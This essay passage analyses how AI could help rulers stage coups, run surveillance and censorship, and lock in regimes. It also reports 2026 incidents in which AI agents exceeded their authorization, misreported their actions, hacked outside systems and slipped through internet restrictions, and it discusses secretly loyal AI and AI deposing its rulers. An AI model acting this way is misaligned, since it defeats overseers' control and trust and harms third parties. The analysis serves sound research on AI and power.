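Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". A review in Australian Outlook explains that they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. Broadcasts help because every officer who hears one knows that the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws heavily on Michael Chwe's work on it. In principle, a tenth of an army can win if the other nine-tenths each support the government but don't know that the others do too.

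Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows how a ruler can contest such a claim. The plotters forced an announcer on state television to say that the army had taken over. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan soon appeared on a private channel by video call, showing that he was free and still giving orders. This fits Singh's theory well, although loyal troops and crowds in the streets also helped defeat the coup.

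A machine built to obey one person would do so whichever side was winning. Plotters could not win over a ruler's machines with a broadcast, and a plotter who controlled such machines would not need to persuade them. Davidson suggests on the AXRP podcast that a coup could succeed if a tenth of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to stay out of politics may therefore help whoever moves first.

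Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, also models coups as a coordination problem, but among a small elite. In this model, only people with weapons, command or proximity affect the outcome. Plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, which Capozza thinks is why close to half of coups succeed however often people attempt them. If this is right, AI that made coups easier would mostly increase the number of attempts and leave the success rate about the same.

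### How much of the work AI can do

Armies have automated weapons much faster than they have replaced soldiers. By most estimates, drones caused the majority of casualties in Ukraine in 2025, but people flew nearly all of them. Some drones could steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to a target if jamming cut the signal. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that its agents had hidden in lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot and that the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare.

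The United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much open to interpretation. In 2023 the department announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but press reports suggested that it had delivered only hundreds by then.

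Drones already let a few people kill many others, which could help a ruler against a crowd or a rebel column. They are much less useful for controlling a population from day to day, because people still have to search homes, guard prisoners and check papers. Drones also need people to load and repair them, and a pilot can refuse an order just as an infantryman can.

AI still played a fairly modest role in government offices in 2025. About 20,000 British civil servants tried an AI assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, mostly on tasks such as drafting and summarising. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" to oversee public contracts. The appointment was largely symbolic, because a state agency had built the system and Rama was responsible for how it worked.

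AI is probably closest to replacing people in software and research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and freed about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. People had chosen the problem and written the test that scored each solution. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that by the summer of 2026 OpenAI was running hundreds of AI agents at once on a single cybersecurity exercise. (An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Engineers still had to set up the tests and deal with the results.

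Physical work remains the biggest gap in AI's ability to replace people. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. But they acknowledge that robots need major technical advances to match people in every manual task. Until then, even a ruler with the best software will need people to build power stations, replace broken chips and grow food.

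### How well AI obeys

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

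According to Jain, developers want a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, but a model that does so may go beyond what the user has authorised. Saddam Hussein had a similar problem with his generals, who fought badly when they had to refer every decision to Baghdad.

The decision is evidence that OpenAI could not yet make its newest model reliably obedient, but it doesn't refute the argument about loyalty. OpenAI was testing whether the model stayed within its instructions, not whom it would serve if two people gave it conflicting orders. A model can exceed its authority while trying to do what its user wants, and a ruler might tolerate that. He would have more reason to worry about a model that misreports its own actions. OpenAI also said it has an extremely high standard for products it releases to the public, and someone in a power struggle might accept a lower one.

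Other incidents in 2026 were more serious. The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity exercise ended up hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods to get into their websites. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot.

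Mint notes that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. A small group with exclusive access would be using models of this kind. The Hugging Face attack also suggests that AI may be less dependable than soldiers in one way. Soldiers usually disobey alone or in small groups, or after secretly agreeing to do so. Copies of the same AI system are likely to share the same faults, so hundreds of them could go wrong together without any prior agreement.

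### Lawful orders and rival suppliers

Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This might work well against a coup, which is illegal almost everywhere. It would offer much less protection from a faction that has already won, because the winner writes the laws. In Franco's Spain, a law-abiding AI would have helped enforce the retroactive Law of Political Responsibilities.

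AI with ethical limits might still refuse a ruler's orders. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, some engineers at an AI company propose such limits, but managers reject the proposal because the limits would make the system less productive. A victor who controlled the developers could also order them to remove the limits, and the safeguard would then depend again on people being willing to refuse.

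Another safeguard is to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one company's systems can stop another's from taking part in a coup. Rulers similarly build rival forces to protect themselves from their armies. Davidson and colleagues support the idea but point out that if all the suppliers build on AI from the same developer, a secret loyalty or security flaw in that AI could affect all of them.

A government with several suppliers can also more easily replace one that refuses its demands. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement included similar limits, so the government did not simply find a more compliant company. But the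 dispute showed that a supplier can lose its government business by refusing. A single supplier would be harder to replace but would also have much more power over the government.

### The people behind the machines

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would depend on the AI and on whoever built and maintained it, so he would face the guardianship dilemma in a new form. Davidson and colleagues give a hypothetical example, though they use it to illustrate how the three risk factors work together. In 2030, the American government puts all advanced AI development under one project. The head of the project makes the military's new systems secretly loyal to himself, then uses combat robots to surround the White House and depose the president.

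AI would probably reduce the number of people who could threaten a ruler. He could watch a few hundred engineers and executives more closely than an army of 100,000, and pay them better. But each of them would be harder to replace than a soldier, and a small group can agree on a plan more easily than an army. The emergency off-switch that Davidson and colleagues suggest for autonomous weapons would create the same difficulty, because whoever held it could disarm the ruler.

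If the ruler used AI to maintain and inspect his other AI systems, he would have no independent way of knowing whether the inspectors were loyal. Davidson and colleagues raise this problem for a country with only one advanced AI project, where the systems that carry out the audits might share the hidden loyalty they are supposed to find.

A ruler could also lose power to the AI itself. Davidson and colleagues think that someone might take power with AI systems that only appear to share his aims, then rule for a while before the systems remove him. They add that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable. The incidents of 2026 may therefore have made some would-be rulers more cautious.

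But a ruler has to hear about such problems before he can act on them. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during testing, and the company cancelled a release it had planned for the following days or weeks. Experts who work for a dictator have more reason to keep quiet, and a dictator who has replaced his experts with AI may have no one else to ask.

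## AI in surveillance, censorship and persuasion

AI can now do much of the reading that East Germany's Stasi needed a huge staff to do. A ruler could use AI this way long before he has machines that can replace his soldiers, and several governments have already started.

### From collecting to deciding

The police have to collect information, identify the people it concerns, read it, link it to other records and decide whom to act against. AI helps with all of these tasks, but with some more than others.

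Collecting information about people is the part of surveillance that needs the least AI. China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the central government approved in 2001, put identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. Phones and cheap cameras have since made it possible to collect far more information than any police force could look at.

Facial recognition lets the police identify people who have not shown an identity card. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a city police department in north-east China ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

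Automated reading of text has changed most since language models appeared. Older software searched for banned words, so Chinese internet users wrote "35 May" to mean 4 June, the date of the 1989 massacre. A language model can often recognise a euphemism or a joke and summarise a long conversation.

Linking records can be powerful even without AI. If someone on a police list of troublesome petitioners books a ticket to Beijing, China's Golden Shield system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a more ambitious system in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority. It combines medical, location and electricity records with data from phones and cameras, and even a database of second-hand cars.

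The Xinjiang system uses simple rules to select people for detention. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but Sania and colleagues report that the police treated things like a changed facial expression as signs of criminality. Sania and colleagues also examine Lavender, a system that recommended targets to the Israeli army in Gaza and wrongly identified about one person in ten. The army says that analysts verified each target, but journalists found that some spent about 20 seconds checking only that the target was male.

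Deciding whom to target limits the other stages, because the police seldom know which patterns in the data identify a future rebel. They do better when they start with a list of people. Moscow police, for example, used facial recognition in the metro to find people who had protested before, and arrested many of them ahead of public holidays.

### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose each person in a country of fifty million produces 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of speech and text a day, or about 15,000 English words. Together they produce one trillion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, an AI system could read them all for $100,000 a day.

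Published prices have been lower than that. When OpenAI released its small model GPT-5 nano in August 2025, it charged $0.05 per million tokens of input. At that price, processing a trillion tokens a day would cost $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. The full GPT-5 cost 25 times as much, or $1.25 million a day, which many governments could also afford.

This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the words, which could be far higher than the cost of reading them. Hardly anyone writes 15,000 words a day, so most of the words would be spoken. At 150 words a minute, 15,000 words take 100 minutes to say. In 2025 OpenAI charged about $0.003 a minute for its cheaper transcription model. At that price, transcribing 100 minutes of speech per person would cost $15 million a day, 300 times as much as having the small model read the text. A government could spend less by running free software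 on its own chips, but it would still need a microphone near every citizen.

The calculation also ignores errors. Suppose one person in 10,000 in a country of 50 million is organising against the government, and the system flags 90 per cent of these people and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 organisers and about 500,000 other people. If an officer needed two hours to check each name, a new list of this length every week would occupy about 25,000 full-time officers.

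A better model could do some of the checking. At GPT-5's 2025 price, processing everything those half a million people had said in a month would cost about $375,000. This would clear many people whose words the cheaper model had misinterpreted. It could do little to identify organisers who never discuss their plans near a phone, or to rule out people who talk angrily and do nothing.

Someone then has to make the arrests, run the courts and guard the prisoners. A ruler who doesn't mind imprisoning innocent people can skip the checking, as the authorities in Xinjiang largely did, but he gives up the advantages of targeted repression.

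### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether AI reduces protest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest (protests, demands and threats) in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which the police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

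Local governments bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers looked at unrest caused by the weather, much as the study of African provinces and American states used rainfall. That unrest had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

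The effect of the purchases on unrest is harder to measure, because the places that bought the most AI were often those with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and tested whether it had less effect where the police already owned more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. This suggests that the police already had enough images but lacked ways to use them.

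Facial-recognition systems bought by public hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference. That counts against the idea that modern, well-run local governments simply had both more AI and less protest. But the police chose how much AI to buy, so the comparison is not a true experiment. The main result is also only weakly significant in its simplest version, and people who protest only in good weather are probably easy to deter. The study is good evidence that AI can reduce everyday unrest, but it provides little evidence about a crisis like that of 1989. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

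Chinese police departments that had bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the best available evidence that AI can already replace part of a security force. Within two years of a first contract with police in an area prone to unrest, AI companies had also produced almost 50 per cent more software than would otherwise be expected, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler whose country has no AI industry can therefore buy software that China's police paid to develop.

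### Arrests in place of welfare

A ruler can also keep people quiet by giving them benefits, which political scientists call co-optation. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance makes co-optation less attractive. A ruler who can't tell radical opponents from mildly unhappy moderates may do best to spend money on everyone, because contented moderates will not join the radicals. If surveillance shows him who the radicals are, he can arrest them instead, which costs less.

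Xu tested the theory by comparing Chinese counties that received parts of the Golden Shield Project at different times. About 40 prefectures seem to have finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished it later. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method.

The second phase added networks of street cameras in about 660 counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. The annual number of political prisoners per county rose by 0.1 in these places compared with other counties. The average was 0.13, so the number almost doubled. Welfare and farm spending still grew in counties with surveillance, but more slowly than elsewhere.

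The prisoner figures are stronger evidence than the spending figures, because some of the extra security budget may have paid for the system itself. Xu also identified the early prefectures from a list of government awards, and that list may have left out others that finished on time. In the second phase, the number of earlier arrests did not predict which counties got cameras, so that comparison is fairer.

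By 2017 the number of prisoners was about the same in both groups of counties. The police may already have arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or people may have learned to hide. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance also makes people obey everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as people get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of breaking the rules.

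Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on income from oil or similar sources. A faction that has just won a war may have no welfare system to cut, so the finding on arrests is probably more relevant to it than the one on spending.

### The Taliban's cameras in Kabul

Kabul had about 850 security cameras when the Taliban took the city in August 2021, according to a spokesman for the defeated security forces. By August 2023 the Taliban said they had installed 62,000 and would extend the network to the whole country within four years, as Siddique reported in *Is The Taliban Creating A Surveillance State In Afghanistan?*. In early 2025 they showed their control room to reporters for the BBC's *Inside the Taliban's surveillance network monitoring millions* and claimed to have 90,000 cameras, about one for every 67 of the city's six million people.

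In September 2026 the interior ministry put the national total at more than 100,000, according to Sputnik Afghanistan, a Russian state outlet. If both figures are right, the network has hardly spread beyond Kabul.

The Taliban say the cameras are there to fight crime. The interior ministry says the cameras and controls on motorcycles cut crime by 30 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but the BBC could not verify the figure. In Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* (2023), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that the network would erode privacy and freedom of assembly.

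Police in the control room told the BBC that they send officers when they see a group who might be using drugs or doing "something suspicious". They could break up a political meeting in the same way. The system can track people by their faces, and one screen sorted them by age, sex and whether they had a beard or a mask. These categories would help enforce the Taliban's rules on appearance, although the government says its morality police have no access to the system. Afghans told the BBC that they feared the cameras would expose dissidents and women who broke the dress rules, but the BBC did not document any arrests of either group through the cameras.

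The operators also zoomed in on Taliban soldiers searching a car at a checkpoint. A ruler can use the same network to watch his own forces, which may matter as much to a new victor as watching the public.

The Taliban still use agents and checkpoints as well as cameras. Middle East Uncovered's *Inside the Taliban's Growing Surveillance Apparatus* cites an Afghan newspaper's report that the intelligence service still sends out agents disguised as beggars and street vendors. AFP's *Taliban govt to mark five years ruling Afghanistan amid tightening daily-life restrictions* (2026) reports more checkpoints than usual in Kabul on the fifth anniversary of the Taliban's victory. Security experts told Radio Azadi, an American-funded broadcaster, that cameras can't prevent every attack.

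The Taliban are also short of money for surveillance. One woman said officials demanded thousands of afghanis from each household for the cameras on her street, in a country where a working woman may earn 5,000 a month. She said they also threatened to cut off water and electricity. The police say contributions were voluntary and much smaller. The surveillance screens carried the brand of Dahua, a Chinese company, so the Taliban may also depend on a foreign supplier for repairs.

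The Taliban government's attempts to restrict internet and smartphone use limit what it could learn from people's phones. It has tried to block the internet nationwide and to ban officials from using smartphones, according to Meduza's *Five years under the Taliban* (2026). It has also released a smartphone keyboard that could give it access to everything people type. Security researchers rated the app a high risk but did not confirm that it was spyware. They found a built-in connection to ChatGPT, possibly for translation.

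### How governments have used language models

Many of the documented cases involve China, partly because OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it bans. The evidence therefore over-represents people who used an American product carelessly. Outsiders can find much less evidence about governments that run their own models.

In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was supposed to search Western social media for posts about protests over human rights in China and send reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used it for this. The tool seemed to run on other models, including one that Meta gives away.

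That October, OpenAI described a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The system would have compared travel bookings with police records. The proposal shows that officials or their contractors saw a use for AI in linking records, though not that they had a working system.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an account that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

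AI may also be helping China's censors. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked file with 133,000 examples of content for a language model to check for political sensitivity, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the system, but its purpose, according to the file, was "public opinion work", a term the Chinese authorities use for censorship and propaganda.

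Democracies have developed similar uses. The *Guardian* and *+972 Magazine* reported in March 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about the people the unit monitors. It was unclear whether the unit had started using the model. The same month, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts, and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas.

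### Persuading people and controlling them

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more striking, because people are less willing to give money away than to tell a researcher they have changed their mind.

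In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Further training for persuasion increased their persuasiveness much more than tailoring the arguments to each person did. A month later, roughly 40 per cent of the persuasive effect remained.

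These experiments show that AI can persuade people who have agreed to debate it. A ruler also has to deal with people who don't want to talk to his chatbot, or who distrust it because they know it is his. They also hear from friends, see the price of bread and know whether the police have taken a neighbour. The experiments compared AI with skilled debaters and canvassers, but neither group has ever kept a dictator in power, so the comparison doesn't show that AI could.

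However, a ruler may not need to persuade many people. In Huang's experiment, crude propaganda lowered readers' opinion of their country but also made them less willing to protest. AI could produce thousands of fake supporters, who might make the government's opponents feel alone even if they convinced no one that the government was good.

AI persuasion could become more useful to a victor who controls which chatbots people can use. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. Someone who relies on such a chatbot for schoolwork, medical advice and news may not notice what it leaves out. The Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment rarely looked for banned news even when they could. No experiment has tested how years of daily chatbot use would affect political opinions.

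### Does AI solve the dictator's information problem?

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn an old weakness of dictatorships into a strength by letting a government process enormous amounts of information in one place. Xu's theory assumes that a ruler can use surveillance to identify his real opponents.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that AI could make a dictator's information worse. AI systems learn from data, and in a dictatorship much of that data comes from people who hide their views and officials who hide their failures. Acting on a system's mistaken predictions can also make them look right. If it predicts trouble in one district, the police go there and record more offences, which seem to confirm the prediction. Journalists, courts and voters may expose such mistakes in a democracy,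 but a dictator has silenced most of the people who would do so. He may also trust a computer more than he trusted his officials.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. He found that an AI censor was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand, because people had stopped writing the things it needed to learn from. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they thought. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, though material from outside China helped. AI may do even worse at predicting revolts, which matters most to a ruler and is much harder than recognising a forbidden post.

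The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of information. AI could probably help a ruler learn things that people can't easily disguise. For example, a government today could use satellite images, without asking any official, to check harvest reports like the inflated ones Mao received. Records of who travels where and who meets whom are also harder to fake than opinions, which may be why Chinese surveillance led to more arrests.

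Farrell and his co-authors have the stronger case when a ruler wants to know how many people would turn against him. In Granovetter's model, whether a person joins a protest depends on how many others he sees in the street, and someone who has never faced that choice may not know what he would do. Listening to private conversations would bring a ruler closer to the truth, but only while people thought they were private. If he arrests people for what they say at home, others learn to be careful there too.

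## Whether a regime with advanced AI could last indefinitely

Even a ruler who could hear every private conversation might lose a war, or die and leave his post to someone who changes course. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last much longer. He uses "totalitarian" for regimes such as Stalin's and Mao's, which tried to remake human nature and control nearly every part of life. These regimes were already very stable while their leaders believed in them, and Caplan thinks the main danger to them came from hidden sceptics inside the party.

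### How autocratic regimes end

Autocratic regimes end in five main ways. Anyone who thinks AI could make a regime permanent has to explain how it would prevent all five.

| How the regime ends | Example | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders overthrow it | Ghana, 1966 | Loyal machines replace the officers and allies who could rebel |
| The public revolts | Iran, 1979 | Police find organisers early, and strikes can't stop automated work |
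| The succession fails | Spain, after 1975 | AI goes on enforcing the founder's goals after his death |
| Foreign enemies defeat it | Germany, 1945 | AI gives the regime a decisive military lead |
| Its own leaders reform it away | Soviet Union, 1985–91 | AI screens future leaders or blocks changes to the regime's goals |

Several of these can happen at once. In the Soviet Union, mass protests and independence movements followed Gorbachev's reforms, and the failed coup of August 1991 destroyed what was left of the party's authority.

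*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2016, and finds that they most often ended through coups or changes guided by the people in power. But it includes democracies, and it defines a regime by its rules for choosing leaders, so a president who abolishes elections to stay in office counts as ending a regime, just as a reformer does. Totalitarian states have usually fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession instead, according to *Stable totalitarianism*.

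Estimates of how long dictatorships last also depend heavily on what counts as an ending. Geddes and colleagues calculate that counting every change of leader as the end of a regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent, because many regimes survive a change of leader. Counting only transitions to democracy overstates it by 100 per cent, because many dictatorships are replaced by another dictatorship. The two measures so differ by a factor of about four.

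The ways autocratic leaders lose power also change over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10 per cent by the time they wrote. After the Cold War, coups removed a smaller share of leaders and revolts a larger one. If a ruler used AI to prevent coups, some other danger might likewise grow.

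### The argument for lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs in which nobody inside or outside a regime can change it or its goals any longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that AI could bring it about, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.)

They assume that AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and would obey. If so, insiders would have no forces to rebel with. 80,000 Hours adds that ordinary people would have no labour to withhold and no way to compel the government, so strikes and uprisings would achieve little.

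Human rulers age, and their successors want different things. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a regime could preserve its goals exactly by storing them digitally. Suppose it keeps three copies of a file, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong before the next check. If the regime restores each digit by majority vote, the chance that the restored digit is wrong is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million. Extra copies are cheap, so the regime need not lose its goals to storage errors.

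A written goal is not enough, because somebody has to interpret it. Soviet leaders from Lenin to Gorbachev all claimed to follow Marx, but they pursued very different policies. The proposed solution is to store a mind along with the text, either an AI system that understands the goals or a detailed simulation of the founder's brain. When a new question came up, the regime could start a copy of this mind in its original state, ask it for a ruling, and shut it down before its opinions could change. Other AI systems would carry out the rulings and check one another for faults.

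Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that technology would allow such an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not predict that anyone will do this.

The last premise is that the regime faces no foreign rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel bases his definition of lock-in on this idea, so that an AI-based singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time. With no internal or foreign enemies, the regime would last until its resources ran out.

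### Succession and the outside world

Caplan wrote before modern AI, but he reached a similar conclusion from the history of communism. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors softened their systems. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let critics of Stalin publish. Khrushchev's own successors stopped most of the public criticism. But as they aged, it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead the country, and in 1985 Gorbachev took over at 54.

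Caplan thinks that later communist leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He argues that poor performance does not explain these changes, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

A totalitarian regime therefore faces a dilemma. If it stays in contact with the outside world, its future leaders may lose their faith. If it isolates itself, as Albania did, it falls behind, and eventually its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A world without free countries would solve the problem, because the regime would have no free country to be compared with or fall behind. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states could also help one another survive, as in George Orwell's *1984*, provided that none of them liberalised.

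North Korea suggests that isolation can keep a regime in power for longer than Caplan expected. The country has fallen far behind South Korea, but its ruling family has managed two successions. The regime has also had nuclear weapons since 2006, so removing it would be extremely risky for neighbouring countries.

Caplan also thinks the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union by considering only hardliners in 1985, and that brain scans might one day expose hidden sceptics. Screening would be harder than this suggests, because Gorbachev seems to have become much more radical in office. A perfect scan in 1985 might have found a loyal communist who wanted to make the system work better. AI that blocked policy changes would be more effective than AI that vetted candidates, but then the new leader would not really be in charge.

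Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. The estimate does not cover a dictatorship in one country, however long it lasts, and is not specifically about AI.

His estimate depends heavily on how many independent countries remain. The probability drops to 0.1 per cent if their number doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one is left. A world government means that only one country is left, so his overall estimate of 5 per cent implies that he saw about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state. His main evidence for unification was the growth of the European Union. It had 27 members when the book came out in 2008 and the same number at the end of 2025, after Croatia had joined and Britain had left.

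### Where the argument could fail

A group that wins power together may fight over whose goals to preserve. In Svolik's models, no independent authority can enforce a deal among the members, but AI might become one. The members could have it enforce a fixed division of power that none of them could later break. But they would first have to agree on the terms and trust whoever built the system. Until the system was running, AI may well make the conflict worse, because the losers could never recover and each member would therefore have an unusually strong reason to strike.

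A ruler could also change his mind, since he might grow bored or come to regret what he had done. Advocates of the lock-in argument can reply that he could order his AI to ignore any later orders that conflict with his original goals. However, a person who has spent his life acquiring power may not want to hand it to a machine, even one that pursues his present goals. If he keeps the power to change course, the regime's goals depend on his moods, and if medicine let him live for centuries, he would have that much longer to change his mind. A committed ideologue seems more likely to bind himself in this way than someone who simply enjoys ruling.

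Errors in the AI's goals are harder to guard against, because majority voting among copies can correct random damage to a few of them but not a mistake that was in the original. The rulers could test the system for years before relying on it, and they could keep the ability to correct it afterwards. But anyone who can correct the goals can also change them, so keeping that ability preserves one of the ways to change the regime that lock-in is supposed to remove. A mistake might also end the rulers' regime and leave the AI in permanent control.

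Economic decline is probably a smaller problem for a regime without rivals. As Caplan points out, a world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. But a regime with advanced AI would have more to maintain than Stalin's did, because its power would depend on chip factories, power stations, mines and a great deal of specialised knowledge. If robots could do all the work this requires, stagnation might not harm the regime. Otherwise, it would still need skilled people, who could bargain with it.

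Exiles might escape into space. The nearest star other than the sun is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply to any message it sent there, and settlers would be hard to control. The usual reply to this argument is that the regime wouldn't need to send orders, because AI systems with the same goals would act the same way wherever they were. The regime could also get there first, or stop anyone else from leaving. 80,000 Hours thinks that the first to reach space might keep control of it indefinitely, but only if settlers can defend what they claim, which is unclear.

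All of these replies are more plausible for a world government than for a government with neighbours, and no world government has ever existed. Bostrom has suggested that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country subdue the rest. Caplan answered that, with modern communications, that country could hardly keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough to do so.

Whether such a regime could last depends partly on how quickly it pulls ahead of its rivals. 80,000 Hours describes how a country with a lasting monopoly on AI might outgrow everyone else. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world economy, and its output rises by 10 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. It would need about 60 years to reach 99 per cent, which would give its rivals plenty of time to copy or steal the technology. If its relative output rose by 50 per cent a year, it would need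 about 14 years. Even then, rivals with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them before becoming helpless. Caplan's objection is convincing if AI progress is gradual, but weaker if AI can rapidly improve itself.

### Longer, very long or permanent

People often conflate three claims that need very different amounts of evidence: that AI would lengthen a regime's expected life, that it would make that life very long, and that it would make the regime permanent. For simplicity, the table assumes that a regime has the same chance of falling every year.

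| Chance of falling each year | Average life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 1 in 23,000 | Practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 37% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 90% | Practically none |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |

Of Levitsky and Way's revolutionary regimes, 71 per cent survived for thirty years, which works out to a little over a 1 in 100 chance of falling each year. If AI halved this risk, such a regime would still almost certainly fall within a thousand years, though the change would matter enormously to the people living under it. AI would have to cut the risk about tenfold for the regime to have a reasonable chance of lasting that long.

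A regime that faces a constant risk of falling each year will eventually fall, even if the risk is low. To have any chance of lasting forever, its risk must keep shrinking, and quickly. For example, if the risk were 1 per cent a year in the first century and halved in each century after that, the regime would have about a 13 per cent chance of never falling.

Researchers could test the claim about regimes' expected life within a few decades by comparing dictatorships that automate their security forces with similar ones that don't, to see which have fewer coups and smoother successions. The study of facial recognition and protest in China is a start, but it measured unrest, not regime survival. Rich and stable regimes will probably buy the most AI, so a simple comparison would make AI look more protective than it is.

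The best evidence on whether a regime could last for a very long time would come from testing each step of the argument separately. Engineers could test whether AI systems keep the same goals over years of use, and whether they pass those goals on accurately when they help to build their successors. Economists could track how long the leading developers stay ahead. History is some help too, mostly as a warning that an institution can survive for a very long time without keeping control. Japan's imperial family has reigned for well over a thousand years, but for much of that time military rulers governed in its name.

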